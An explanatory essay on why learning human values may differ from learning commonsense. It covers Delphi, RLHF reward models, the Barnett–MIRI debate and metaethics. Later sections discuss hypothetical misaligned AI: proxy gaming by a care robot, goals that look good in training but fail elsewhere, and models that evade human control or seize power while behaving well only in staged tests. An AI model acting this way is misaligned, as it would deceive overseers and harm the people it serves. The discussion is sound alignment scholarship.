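# How human values differ from commonsense knowledge as something for machines to learn

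## How machines learned commonsense, and why values were expected to follow

Commonsense knowledge is what most people take for granted about everyday objects, events and other people. For example, a lit stove burns anyone who touches it, soup left on the heat for hours boils dry, and someone who winces as she stands up is probably in pain. Nobody teaches these things as a subject, and for decades researchers could get only a small fraction of them into a computer. Computers now have a great deal of this knowledge, and they learned most of it from text people wrote for other purposes.

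Human values are people's judgements about what is good, bad, fair or worth having. Some researchers expect machines to learn values from text, as they learned commonsense, and a few think machines largely have. Others argue that values are too different from commonsense for the comparison to hold, because people disagree about values, revise them on reflection, and have no agreed way to decide whether a value judgement is right. This dispute is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

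A home-care robot looking after an old woman with unsteady hands has to know that stoves burn. If she says she wants to cook her own dinner, it also has to judge whether to let her, help her, or turn off the gas against her wish. The claim about stoves has a ground truth, an answer that doesn't depend on the learner and that anyone can use to check its output. But her daughter and her doctor may disagree about whether her independence outweighs the risk of a burn, and she may think differently about it next week. So it helps to distinguish stated values, the evaluative judgements people give when asked or reveal in ratings and text, from reflective values, the judgements they would hold after more information, time and careful thought.

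### From hand-written rules to text

Researchers first tried to give machines commonsense by writing it down. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project that employed people for decades to enter everyday facts and rules in a formal logic, so that a program could draw conclusions from them. The collection grew to millions of entries, but by most accounts it never came near what an ordinary adult knows.

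Choi (2022), in *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, explains why logic-based efforts stalled. (She led commonsense research at the Allen Institute for AI, so this is partly a participant's history.) People draw everyday inferences from partial evidence and drop them when more arrives, so a logic that admits only conclusions that are certain would produce hardly any of them. Her example is a drawing by the psychologist Roger Shepard of two monsters running through a tunnel. Viewers see at once that the one behind is hostile and the one in front is afraid, although Shepard gave them identical faces. If viewers learn that the monsters are practising a dance, they drop the inference.

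According to Choi, scale was the bigger obstacle. People must supply a logical system's concepts and rules in advance, and the ones scientists wrote by hand proved too narrow and brittle for situations they had not foreseen. Attaching probabilities to the rules does not help much, because the system still has too few concepts and rules.

Developers succeeded by leaving the knowledge in ordinary language. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next word of a text. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the right word more likely, across an enormous quantity of writing. No one enters the fact that stoves can burn people, but a network will do better at finishing a sentence about a child who reached for the stove if it represents that fact, so training favours networks that do. Researchers use the term world model for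 a system's representation of how things are and what will follow from an action.

Choi's group first supplemented such networks with ATOMIC, a collection of about 1.3 million everyday facts and rules in plain English, which it used to train a model named COMET. Given a sentence about a man named Gary who stacks kindling and logs and drops some matches, COMET inferred that he probably wanted to start a fire and had needed to get a lighter first. ATOMIC has no entry on stacking kindling, so COMET had generalized. The group then had GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, write a similar collection, which Choi reports was larger, better and more diverse than the human-written one. In 2022 she still judged commonsense far from solved. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-4 could answer most such questions in plain conversation, without a special collection of everyday facts.

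By then the group had already applied the same method to moral judgement. It trained a model named Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million examples of people's ethical judgements on everyday situations. Delphi had to account for details that change a judgement. For example, helping a friend is good, but helping a friend spread fake news is not. People who checked its verdicts agreed with 80 to 92 percent of them, against 52.3 percent for GPT-3 without the extra training, and Choi concluded that scale alone does not give a language model human values. She also reported bias in Delphi's answers and wanted the Norm Bank to represent more cultures. Delphi had learned to predict what people would say about a case, and Choi was firm that this gave it no moral authority over anyone.

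### Training on human judgements

GPT-4 did not rely on scale alone either. A network that has only learned to predict text can continue a cruel sentence as readily as a kind one, so developers usually add training on human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. From many such choices developers train a reward model, a second network that gives every answer a score. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the usual assumption is that

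P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two answers have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one. If one answer leads by two points, the chance that a rater prefers it is about 88 percent. Training sets the scores so that these predicted chances fit the raters' actual choices as well as possible. In the last step, developers adjust the language model until it produces answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers commonly start the reward model from a copy of the language model, so it starts with whatever that model has learned about stoves and people.

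The score is now the system's objective, meaning that training selects for choices that raise it. It is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. Suppose the robot's developers use nurses' ratings of short videos of it at work as a proxy for good care, and train a reward model on those ratings. A robot that cheerfully does everything for its patient might score very well while she loses the ability to do things for herself.

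This matters more under greater optimization pressure, meaning when training or planning selects more strongly for a high score. The robot does roughly what the nurses liked when the pressure is light, but under heavy pressure it may find behavior that scores well for reasons no nurse had in mind.

A separate hazard is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is later used for. The nurses may have rated the robot by day, in a clinic with electric stoves and talkative patients, but its own patient has a gas stove and gets confused at night. The robot's knowledge of stoves and its judgement about her wishes both have to remain accurate under these new conditions.

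### The inference from commonsense to values

The history suggests an argument about values, which one can set out like this:

1. Everyday commonsense is too large, too tacit and too dependent on circumstances for anyone to write down.
2. Machines acquired it all the same, by training on human text.
3. Values have the features that defeated hand-coding in the case of commonsense, and human text is full of them.
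4. If a machine can judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and people can consult its judgements, then most of the work of specifying values is done.

The first three premises make it fairly probable that machines can learn to judge outcomes about as well as people do. Together with the fourth, they imply that specifying values is much easier than it seemed when researchers expected to have to spell them out.

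*Is GPT-3 the death of the paperclip maximizer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put forward a version of this expectation in GPT-3's day. It disputed the thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips sacrifices everything else to that goal. The post suggested that a model could quite conceivably simulate human commonsense, people's grasp of what a speaker means, and their ethical decisions much as it simulates their language. A builder could then make this simulated human judgement part of how the machine chooses its actions.

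The fullest statement came from Matthew Barnett in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He addressed Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had warned for years that advanced AI would be very hard to make safe. Barnett returned to a parable of Yudkowsky's in which your mother is in a burning building and you have a genie that grants wishes literally. You wish for her to be farther from the centre of the building, and the genie hurls her out of it. You could add that she must survive, but then she might come out alive and horribly burned. Yudkowsky's point was that a safe wish would have to include everything you care about, and that the total, though finite, is not small.

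Barnett answered that GPT-4 generally does what users mean, not merely what their words say, and that it can tell good outcomes from bad about as accurately as an average person. He took the "value identification problem" to be that of producing an explicit function that people can consult to find the value of an outcome. A machine that merely understood human values would not solve this problem, because it might lie or stay silent. GPT-4 gives its judgments openly, so a developer could ask a successor of GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and use the reply as the function. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and he did not think the identification problem was completely solved.

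Barnett also found the analogy with learned knowledge in MIRI's own writings. In one of its research agendas, MIRI notes that nobody could write down a rule for recognizing cats in pictures, though a system can learn to recognize them from examples. It suggests that systems might learn human intentions the same way. If that is right, Barnett argued, the complexity of values shows only that machines must learn them, and is little evidence about whether the learning will be hard.

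### Understanding values and caring about them

Yudkowsky replied in the discussion under the post that he had never doubted that a very capable machine could predict what people approve of. He said the hard part was getting human values into the machine's preferences, the things it works to bring about, and that accurate prediction does not accomplish this. The complexity of human values matters because, if the method for instilling preferences is unreliable, it is more likely to miss a complicated target than a simple one. He compared progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine. The machine would use them if anyone could build it, but they are no reason to expect that anyone can.

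Soares put it more briefly in a remark that Barnett quotes: "the hard bit is in making it care". Bensinger had made the point years earlier in an essay about a genie that knows what you want but does not care. He argued that programmers write the machine's first goals while they understand human values poorly, and that those goals keep driving the machine long after it understands them perfectly. His argument rests on the claim that the world corrects false beliefs but not bad preferences.

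Barnett replied that he had already granted all this. His claim was about stating what the machine should care about, which MIRI had also called hard. He cited a 2017 talk in which Soares used the cartoon of Mickey Mouse and the enchanted broom. Mickey wants a full cauldron, the broom floods the room, and Soares's first diagnosis is that the objective left out other things Mickey cares about. Bensinger's genie also does harm by faithfully pursuing a badly written goal. A machine that people can query, and that judges outcomes about as well as a person, would then be real progress on one of the two problems, even if the other remained unsolved.

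Barnett's quotations support him fairly well on the history. Soares's further reply is harder to answer, because it denies that GPT-4 supplies what was missing. He said the difficulty is to name things that stay good when a powerful system pursues them as hard as it can. It was never to resolve ordinary dilemmas, such as knowing to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, and resolving those at a human level does not reveal which things stay good. Barnett answered that GPT-4 could nearly match ordinary people at naming such things. Soares thought ordinary people could not do it either, at least not directly. Careful people might manage it indirectly, by pointing the machine at whatever humans would endorse on reflection. But if the machine consulted its own model of human reflection instead, small flaws in that model could grow into large differences in where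 it ended up.

Barnett considered a standard above human level unreasonable, and he could not find it in the parable, which refers to the judgements that "you would make". That phrase can mean either the values people state or those they would hold on reflection, and much of the disagreement comes from this ambiguity. The rest is about optimization pressure. A judge as good as an average person is adequate for a robot that occasionally consults it about dinner, but may be far from adequate for a system that searches millions of plans for the one the judge rates highest.

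Other participants doubted that predicting preferences and having them are so clearly separate in a language model. They argued that a language model only produces text, so predicting a helpful answer is nearly the same as giving one. They added that nobody had shown by inspecting GPT-4 that it predicts human preferences without having any of its own. One participant took a more moderate view, accepting that current models care about people's preferences in some sense but asking whether they would still care as they became more capable and their users pushed them harder.

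One contributor recast the worry in terms of simplicity. Suppose that training tends to instil the simplest goal that performs well (an assumption, and a debatable one). Write K(g | W) for the length of the shortest description of a goal g to a system that already has world model W. As W improves, human values become easy to point to, and K(values | W) falls. The trouble is that K(rival | W) falls as well, for every other goal that would perform well in training, and the result depends on the difference

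K(values | W) − K(rival | W).

GPT-4's good answers are evidence that the first term is small. They leave the difference open.

About a year later, Barnett said he had worded the post carelessly and restated its main idea. He wrote that around 2015, many people in AI safety imagined a machine that follows a subtly flawed goal to its logical extreme. Language models, he argued, do not generally behave like that and instead carry out instructions the way the user meant. This claim is stronger than the one about a judge of outcomes because it concerns what models do as well as what they can tell people, and it describes the models of that time. One reviewer of the exchange thought the post had identified a real change of mind, because in 2007 the community had believed it was impossible to safely extract even approximate human values in a convenient form. Another thought the post was extremely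 important but poorly executed, and that the discussion had made essentially no progress.

### Three achievements under one name

Part of the reason is that people use "learning values" for three different achievements. A robot *predicts stated values* if it can say what the patient, her daughter or most people would answer if asked whether the patient should cook. It *matches reflective values* if its verdict agrees with the one they would reach later, for example after the daughter had watched her mother cook for a month and read about burns. It *acts on* either kind of values if it follows the verdict, even when nobody is watching and another action would score higher.

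Barnett's evidence is mostly about prediction, with some about action in ordinary use, while Yudkowsky's reply is about action. Here are the alleged differences between values and commonsense, each with the achievement it threatens.

| Alleged difference | What it threatens |
| --- | --- |
| People disagree about values much more than about stoves. | Action. A model can predict what each camp will say, and still has to side with someone. |
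| Value judgements are evaluative: they recommend, where commonsense mostly describes. | Action. A system can represent a recommendation accurately and have no tendency to follow it. |
| People change their values when they learn more and think longer. | Matching reflective values. Text records the judgements people have made so far. |
| No agreed standard marks a value judgement right or wrong. | Matching reflective values. Developers have no answer key to train or test against. |
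| An approximately right objective may fail when a system optimizes it strongly. | Action, and above all action by very capable systems. |

The sceptics' objections barely affect the prediction of stated values, because predictions can be checked against the answers people give. The sceptics can therefore accept nearly everything Barnett says about GPT-4's verdicts and still reject the fourth premise, that a judge of this kind is most of what is needed.

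However, a machine may not need a full set of human values to act safely. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that safety depends mainly on a system's motivation to reject options for going rogue. That motivation applies to actions more than to long-term outcomes, and it need not closely resemble human motivation. A robot that reliably refuses to lock its patient in or deceive her family could be safe to have in the house with only a rough idea of how much she values independence, though it would still have to make everyday decisions, such as what to do about dinner.

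People disagreed about whether the two kinds of learning are alike before GPT-4. Tan Zhi Xuan, who works in computational cognitive science, gave a talk in the GPT-3 era urging alignment researchers to draw on a wider range of philosophy. In the forum discussion that followed, Tan suggested that building a machine that follows commonsense might be about as hard as defining the good, because commonsense includes social and moral sense. A commenter disagreed and gave two reasons to expect machines to learn commonsense. Children learn it without any theory of ethics, and anything that imitates people well must have it implicitly, as GPT-3 did to some extent. The commenter added that neither reason would apply to learning human values.

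The last claim is hard to accept as it stands. Another reader objected that children also learn right from wrong, and a good imitation of people will include their moral talk. The commenter then conceded that machines would probably learn right from wrong about as well as a child does, but argued that errors in values matter more than errors in commonsense. A machine that carries out limited tasks sensibly can get by with somewhat faulty commonsense, while one that pursues its own notion of right as hard as possible needs that notion to be nearly perfect. On this version of the argument, values may be no harder to learn than commonsense, and the danger comes from how a builder uses them afterwards.

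Yudkowsky distrusts the comparison with children for another reason. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a written conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander, he points out that some animals grow thicker fur in cold weather. The cold does not contain the instructions for growing fur, and exposing another species to the same cold would not be enough to make it grow a coat. Upbringing may similarly draw out values that a child's inherited make-up is ready to form. If so, the same upbringing could produce something quite different in a neural network. The analogy has less force against Barnett's argument, because he relies on answers that GPT-4 actually gives, not on a forecast from how children develop. But it is a reason not to assume that a network that has learned to give a decent person's answers has also acquired the dispositions that lead a decent person to act on them.

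## What could make a value judgement correct

The robot in the old woman's kitchen might keep two lists, one of what is in her cupboards and one of what she wants for dinner. If butter is on both lists but there is none in the house, the robot should cross it off the cupboard list. Crossing it off the dinner list too would make both lists match the kitchen, but it wouldn't get her the butter she wants.

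The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe used a similar case in her book *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But as Michael Thompson explains in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), if a list doesn't match the basket, the detective changes his list, whereas the shopper changes what is in his basket. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. Beliefs, like the detective's list, have to fit the world, whereas people with a desire or an intention try to make the world fit it.

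Descriptions and evaluations differ in roughly the same way. The description "The burner is on" is false if the burner is off. But the evaluation "She ought to have a say about her dinner" isn't false just because her daughter never gives her one, and if it is right, her daughter should start giving her one.

A system that learns values from people starts by describing what they value, and a mismatch is an error in the description. For example, if Delphi, the model trained on everyday ethical judgements, predicted that people would call a white lie rude and they called it kind, Delphi was wrong. A reward model is also a description while developers are fitting it to raters' choices. Once they train a language model on its scores, the same reward model becomes a standard, and a low score counts against the answer. A reward model can accurately describe what raters chose without being a good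 standard for answers.

### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume asked where orders of this kind could get their authority. In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) he complained that writers on morality reason for a while about what is the case and then start writing about what ought to be, without explaining the step. Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* gives the usual slogan for his point, "No-Ought-From-Is": nobody can deduce a moral conclusion from premises that contain no moral words. (Scholars still dispute whether Hume thought the step impossible or only harder than other writers had noticed.)

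The robot may know that the stove is hot, that the woman's hands shake and that burns heal slowly at her age. It can't deduce from these facts alone that it should turn off the gas. It also needs a premise such as "prevent serious burns even when she objects", which it can't derive from more facts about stoves or hands.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, apply the point to machines and state it more exactly. Let p be all the premises of an argument and c its conclusion. Write N for "is normative", meaning that it guides action, and G(p, c) for "p fully grounds c". Then

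N(c) and G(p, c) together imply N(p).

The grounding condition rules out inferences that add an ethical claim without supporting it. For example, "few people tell the truth" logically implies that either some people are not truthful or deception is ethical, because a true statement stays true when any other claim is added to it with "or". The premise does nothing to support the claim that deception is ethical.

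### What a learner of stated values can check

A good reply to all this is that a machine that learns stated values does have a ground truth, namely the answers people give. "Most people think it is wrong to lock an old woman out of her own kitchen" is a descriptive statement, even though it contains the word "wrong", and anyone can check it by asking enough people. Kim and colleagues would agree, since one of their examples of a descriptive statement is that many people find deception unethical. Predicting what people disapprove of is then the same kind of task as predicting whether they take milk in their tea.

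This reply seems right, and it refutes the claim that machines can't learn values because values aren't facts. But it doesn't settle what the robot should do. The robot needs a further premise to get from "most people think this is wrong" to "don't do it", and the obvious candidate is that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues accept that this premise closes the logical gap, but they reject it. They point out that people cheat a little, so a machine that imitated them would cheat too. They add that people don't even want to have the values they observe in one another, because they know they will observe bad behavior along with the good.

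Both objections are much stronger against copying what people do than against copying what they say. Someone who pads an expense claim will usually tell an interviewer that padding is wrong, and a machine that learns from what people say would learn that answer. The same applies to one of the paper's best examples, a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. Kim and colleagues warn that on a crowded New York street it would have become a "demon wheelchair", but presumably few of the people jostling there would say that a wheelchair should jostle too.

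A historical example counts against using stated values as the standard of correctness. In 1838 the delegates at Pennsylvania's constitutional convention voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote. A system could have predicted that verdict perfectly and recommended an injustice. The verdict was the delegates' own judgement, so they weren't failing to live up to it. Anyone who thinks they were wrong is relying on some standard other than the vote count.

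Kim and colleagues make a similar complaint about the Moral Machine, a website that collected over 30 million answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars. They suggest that "Opinions about a Machine" would be a more accurate name. One research group proposed to combine such answers by giving each option points according to how highly people rank it, and to treat the option with the most points as the right one. The argument is valid, but one of its premises is that the option with the most points is right, and no tally of votes can show that.

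They would rather base a machine's behavior on ethical principles and use facts about opinion to apply them. One of their principles is that your reasons for an action must still make sense if everyone who has those reasons acts the same way. Suppose you steal a watch from an open display because you want it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole watches, the shop would lock them up and you couldn't get away with it, so the theft fails the test. Opinion matters when applying the test to driving. In some places drivers push into moving traffic without waiting for a gap, and other drivers expect this and make room. Pushing in passes the test there, but a self-driving car might need survey data on what drivers expect.

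That seems a sensible use of survey facts, but it doesn't settle which principle to choose. Kim and colleagues say their principle comes from a logical analysis of action and doesn't rely on moral intuition. Many philosophers doubt that logic alone can establish such a principle. A developer who chose it over, say, "do whatever produces the most welfare" would be making a value judgement, and someone could reasonably ask what makes that judgement correct.

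### Where an answer key might come from

Philosophers call this part of their subject metaethics, and its main positions have quite different consequences for ground truth.

Moral realists hold that some value judgements are true whatever anyone thinks. If the woman's daughter, her doctor and every nurse in the country thought it fine to lock her in her room, all of them could be mistaken. On this view there are correct answers, but developers don't have a list of them. Human judgements are evidence of what the answers are, but they may be unreliable. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines one reason to suspect that they are. Evolutionary debunking arguments start from the idea that natural selection would have favoured judgements that helped our ancestors leave descendants, whether or not those judgements were true. If this is a good reason to distrust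 human judgements, a machine that reproduces them accurately will be unreliable in the same way, and collecting more ratings from people won't correct the problem.

Constructivists and ideal-observer theorists connect correctness with what people would judge under better conditions. Constructivists usually have in mind a fair procedure for reaching agreement, while ideal-observer theorists usually imagine a fully informed, impartial and consistent judge. On both views, the ground truth is something like people's reflective values, and the robot can be right or wrong about them. But these judgements are hypothetical, and nobody can make the daughter fully informed and impartial and then ask her about the stove. It is also an open question whether different people would reach the same verdict after reflection.

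The answer also has to be independent of the robot. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 papers, points out that autonomous systems may not only act on human values but also shape how they develop. If the daughter does most of her thinking about her mother's care in conversation with the robot, the robot has helped to form the answer it will be judged against.

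Expressivists think that "it is wrong to lock her in" expresses an attitude, such as disapproval or commitment to a plan, rather than reporting a fact. Such attitudes have the shopper's direction of fit, so there are no facts they must match to be correct. An expressivist can still condemn locking her in as strongly as anyone, and can criticize people whose attitudes are inconsistent or depend on false beliefs. An expressivist can even say it is *true* that locking her in is wrong, meaning only that it is wrong. If expressivists are right, developers can't settle which attitudes to build into a machine by measuring the attitudes people have, and must take a moral stand themselves.

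Even widespread disagreement about values among thoughtful people doesn't show that there is nothing to be right about, though people often argue that it does. In the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, while two Australian researchers blamed a bacterium. They argued for years, but the question had a correct answer throughout. To show that values are different, you would have to show that people would still disagree if they were fully informed and thinking clearly, and that the best explanation is that there is no correct answer.

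Many everyday disputes about values are partly disputes about facts. The daughter may think that a serious burn is likely while the doctor thinks it is rare, and hospital records might settle that. If they still disagreed after accepting all the same facts, the case against ground truth would be stronger, though a realist could reply that one of them was biased or that the question was hard.

Disagreement still causes a practical problem on any of these views. Developers can often use popular agreement as an easy substitute for the truth about stoves, because nearly everyone agrees and anyone can check. They can't do that with a contested value judgement, even if it has a correct answer.

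### Words that describe and judge at once

Ordinary language mixes description and evaluation more than all this suggests. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams called concepts such as treachery, brutality and courage "thick". If you hear that a carer is cruel, you learn that she makes people suffer and doesn't much mind, as well as that the speaker condemns her. A thin word like "bad" would tell you very little about what she did. Hilary Putnam used "cruel" to argue against any sharp division between facts and values. For example, a historian can explain a rebellion by citing the king's cruelty, which is a factual explanation even though "cruelty" is still a criticism.

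Commonsense is full of words like this. Whether it is "safe" for someone to cook depends on how likely a burn is and on how much risk is worth taking for a dinner she has made herself. Rude, clumsy, generous and healthy are similar. A machine could hardly learn to talk about daily life without learning to apply such words, so Tan seems right that commonsense includes some social and moral sense. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with Tan as lead author, suggests that language models may approximate the meaning of many evaluative words by imitating how people write. That makes values seem closer to what machines have already learned.

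Defenders of the division reply that "cruel" combines a description, roughly "knowingly causes suffering without concern", with disapproval. A machine could then learn the description without the disapproval. Critics respond that you can't apply the word to new cases unless you understand why people disapprove. For example, a definition written in advance is unlikely to settle whether it is cruel to talk to the daughter about her mother as if the mother weren't there.

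Language models apply such words to new cases, and either side can use this as evidence. A model that does it well may understand why people disapprove without sharing their judgement, just as an anthropologist can learn which foods a community calls unclean and go on eating them. So thick concepts make it easier to believe that machines learn evaluation along with commonsense, but they are much weaker evidence that machines will act on it.

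### When neither option is better

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equal. People usually assume that if two options are comparable, one is better or they are equal. Options that are on a par don't fit on a single scale, which is where a reward model has to put every answer.

A small improvement shows how this differs from equality. Suppose A is the woman cooking her own dinner at some risk, B is the robot cooking it safely for her, and after careful thought neither seems better. Let A+ be the same as A but with the radio on, which she enjoys, so that A+ is clearly better than A. If A and B were equal, A+ would also be better than B. But to most people the radio would not seem to settle the choice between A+ and B, so A and B are not equal.

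No single score s can represent these judgements. If neither A nor B is better than the other, then s(A) = s(B). Since A+ is better than A, s(A+) > s(A). So s(A+) > s(B), which is the conclusion people resist.

The same thing happens in the standard formula for reward models, which turns the difference between two answers' scores into the chance that a rater prefers one to the other. Suppose raters split evenly between A and B, and 99 percent of them prefer A+ to A. To fit this, the model must give A and B equal scores and score A+ higher by ln 99, or about 4.6 points. The formula then predicts that 99 percent will prefer A+ to B. If raters actually split about evenly between A+ and B, the model has to get at least one of the three comparisons badly wrong.

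Ratings like these don't prove that Chang is right, because they would look the same if half the raters put safety first and half put independence first, each with an ordinary ranking. Some philosophers also think that in hard cases one option is better but we can't tell which, and others think it is vague which is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the more modest claim that people have *preferential gaps*, pairs of options where they neither prefer one nor find the two equally good, and cite experiments in which people show such gaps. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They recommend methods that can leave a pair unranked, such as giving each option several scores or a range of scores.

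Descriptive comparisons can have a similar problem. It isn't obvious whether a city that covers more ground is bigger than one with more people. But you can report each city's area and population without saying which is bigger, whereas the robot still has to decide who cooks dinner.

### Two meanings of "human values"

One participant in the 2023 debate about GPT-4 concluded from the discussion under Barnett's post that people were talking past each other. Barnett and most commenters used "human values" to mean stated values, which you get by asking people what they value or what they would do in various situations. The MIRI side meant reflective values, something closer to what Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

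The participant agreed that GPT-4 could supply stated values, but thought that reflective values would take moral deliberation and new ideas. They considered this about as hard as original work in science and far beyond GPT-4, and they weren't sure that the idea of reflective values was even coherent. A more capable model might do that kind of thinking, but people would still need a way to tell whether it had done it well.

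Barnett partly agreed. In the notes to *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* he treats coherent extrapolated volition as something to aspire to rather than the minimum for avoiding extinction. He also quotes Yudkowsky saying that by "difficult" he means getting a system not to kill everyone, rather than matching exact human values or resolving dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree. In the discussion Barnett added that Yudkowsky had recommended building machines for limited tasks before attempting one that acts on its own judgement about everything. For example, a machine told to cure cancer without harming patients needs a much less complete account of what is good.

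This is a fair defence of stated values as a target for limited machines, but it doesn't apply to a system that people trust to decide what they ought to want. Yudkowsky had that harder case in mind when he wrote in 2008 that training examples can't fully define the boundaries of "good", because people haven't yet imagined most of the borderline cases and would have to debate how to judge them.

The same ambiguity is common in published research. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), from Google and several other institutions, read 94 papers on value alignment for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They found that 79 percent neither defined nor described values, 82 percent used preferences in place of values, and 91 percent did not name any particular group whose values the system should follow. IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, writes that most widely deployed systems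 also treat behavior that matches people's preferences as behavior that matches their values.

The exact percentages should be treated with some caution. Smart and colleagues had two readers judge each paper, and the readers agreed only 75 percent of the time on whether it defined value. Their kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.22, though kappa tends to be low when most of the answers are the same. The sample was also likely to contain a lot of preferences, because the group started from four well-known papers that helped establish training on human preferences and then looked at papers that cited them.

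Leaving "values" undefined isn't always careless either. Some writers on alignment deliberately use the word as a placeholder for whatever turns out to be worth aiming at, and an engineer can improve a method for fitting ratings without a theory of ethics. The mistake is to treat a better fit to ratings as progress on values in general. OpenAI's account of training GPT-3 to follow instructions, one of the four starting papers, avoids this mistake by describing the result as alignment with the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly OpenAI's own labellers and researchers.

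## Whether the world corrects mistaken values as it corrects mistaken beliefs

Suppose the home-care robot believes that the handle of an iron pan stays cool on a lit burner. The first time it passes the pan to the old woman, she will cry out and drop it, and the robot's plan for dinner will fail. Now suppose the robot is right about every pan in the kitchen but cares more about keeping her quiet than about letting her run her own life. It could keep her quiet for years without ever getting a surprising result that gave it a reason to change.

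Yudkowsky relied on this contrast in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions," he wrote. Questions about what the world is like have roughly one set of right answers, so almost any training that rewards success will push a system towards them. Goals are less constrained, because a system can consistently hold any of a great many goals and still endorse it on reflection. Training can weed out only goals that lead to bad scores on the training cases, so a goal that leads to good scores there and terrible behavior elsewhere can survive.

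His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection selected our ancestors only for how many descendants they left. It gave people the abilities that eventually took them to the Moon, but not the aim of having as many descendants as possible. MIRI had made a similar point in a 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*: people who learn what sex evolved for don't decide that contraceptives are abhorrent.

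Yudkowsky admits that this is a single case, but he thinks it deserves great weight because it is the only one in which such a process has produced general intelligence. Quintin Pope disputes the comparison in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He argues that evolution could only alter genes, which shape a brain's learning indirectly, whereas developers adjust the whole trained network. The robot's developers, for example, can correct the very network that decides whether to lock the kitchen door. This difference is a good reason not to estimate a failure rate from the human case. But developers still make their corrections by scoring what a network does, so they too can miss a goal that never shows in its behavior.

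### What the phrase covers

In the 2023 discussion of Barnett's post, a commenter defending MIRI's position said that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against wrong preferences. The commenter was supporting Yudkowsky's point that complicated values are easier to miss than simple ones. The argument combines several claims, some more secure than others.

Bad values need not make a system any worse at prediction. Someone indifferent to human welfare can be an excellent astronomer or economist, whereas a flaw in reasoning that stopped them from learning economics would probably hurt their astronomy as well. The commenter imagined developers who want an AI to maximize the amount of diamond in the universe. Suppose the AI ends up wanting to calculate digits of pi instead, but believes that making diamonds will help it do so, perhaps because its programmers want to see diamonds.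 It will make diamonds just as diligently, so training will not favor an AI that really wants them.

Another claim is that skills reinforce one another in a way that values don't. If the diamond-making AI also has to play Atari games, getting better at one game will tend to help with the others, but it won't make the AI care more about diamonds. Developers also don't have to teach a capable system every fact about the economy, because it can work out the rest from good reasoning habits and some basic knowledge. The commenter saw no similar shortcut for making a system care about a complicated state of the economy, since reasoning well doesn't make a system want any particular thing.

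The last claim is that nothing would push an AI from half-right values to fully right ones, for example from liking carbon atoms to liking diamonds. An AI does have a reason to complete a half-learned set of skills, because the missing skills are usually useful whatever it wants.

The claim about prediction is hard to dispute, since even a con artist has to understand trust very well. The other two claims depend much more on how developers train a system, and critics attacked them on that point.

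### Corrections that come from the trainers

One critic replied that reality fails to correct preferences only contingently, because developers choose what training scores. If they make half of the training examples and half of every test set about doing the right thing, a model will be penalized as much for choosing badly as for getting a fact wrong. The robot would be penalized as much for a wrong decision about the kitchen door as for a wrong prediction about the pan.

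The critic also thought that training pushes half-right values to improve, because feedback grows finer as learning proceeds. A model that has learned "don't lie" but would tell a Nazi where someone is hiding will lose points for that, and so learn the exception. Similarly, a simulated robot learning to walk stumbles forward before it walks cleanly. Learning not to hurl coffee across the kitchen when someone asks for a cup could be part of the same lesson as learning not to kill everyone when someone asks for a cure for cancer. On this view, any pull towards skill and away from good values comes from the training method, which developers control.

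This is a good answer to the claim about half-right values, at least while training lasts and includes the exceptions that matter. But the pressure to correct a value comes from people who thought of the exception and scored it, so if nobody thought of the Nazi at the door, the model keeps its half-learned rule. The critic expected MIRI's side to reply, roughly, that a system that solves hard problems will have to act in ways unlike anything in its training set, and that somewhere among those unfamiliar cases it will have learned to want something people don't.

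*Broadening the training set for alignment* suggests that developers train models on more kinds of ethical decisions, in more varied contexts. A model might have to decide whether to evade human control, how to run the world if it got the chance, or how to think about its own goals. It also warns that such training could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system. Presumably a model that realized a chance to seize power was staged would learn mainly how to behave in staged situations. This approach is also limited, as the defender of MIRI's position had pointed out, because nobody would be left to give an AI a bad mark for destroying the world.

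Another participant argued that people are part of reality too, and that they may destroy an agent or change it against its will if they find its goals bad enough. Human values do get corrected this way, and a carer who bullies her patients may well lose her job. But she loses it only if someone finds out and has the power to dismiss her, so the same pressure also rewards bullying that nobody notices. By contrast, someone who wrongly believes a hot pan is cool gets burned on touching it, whether or not anyone else knows about the mistake.

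### Why a capable system might fix its arithmetic and keep its goals

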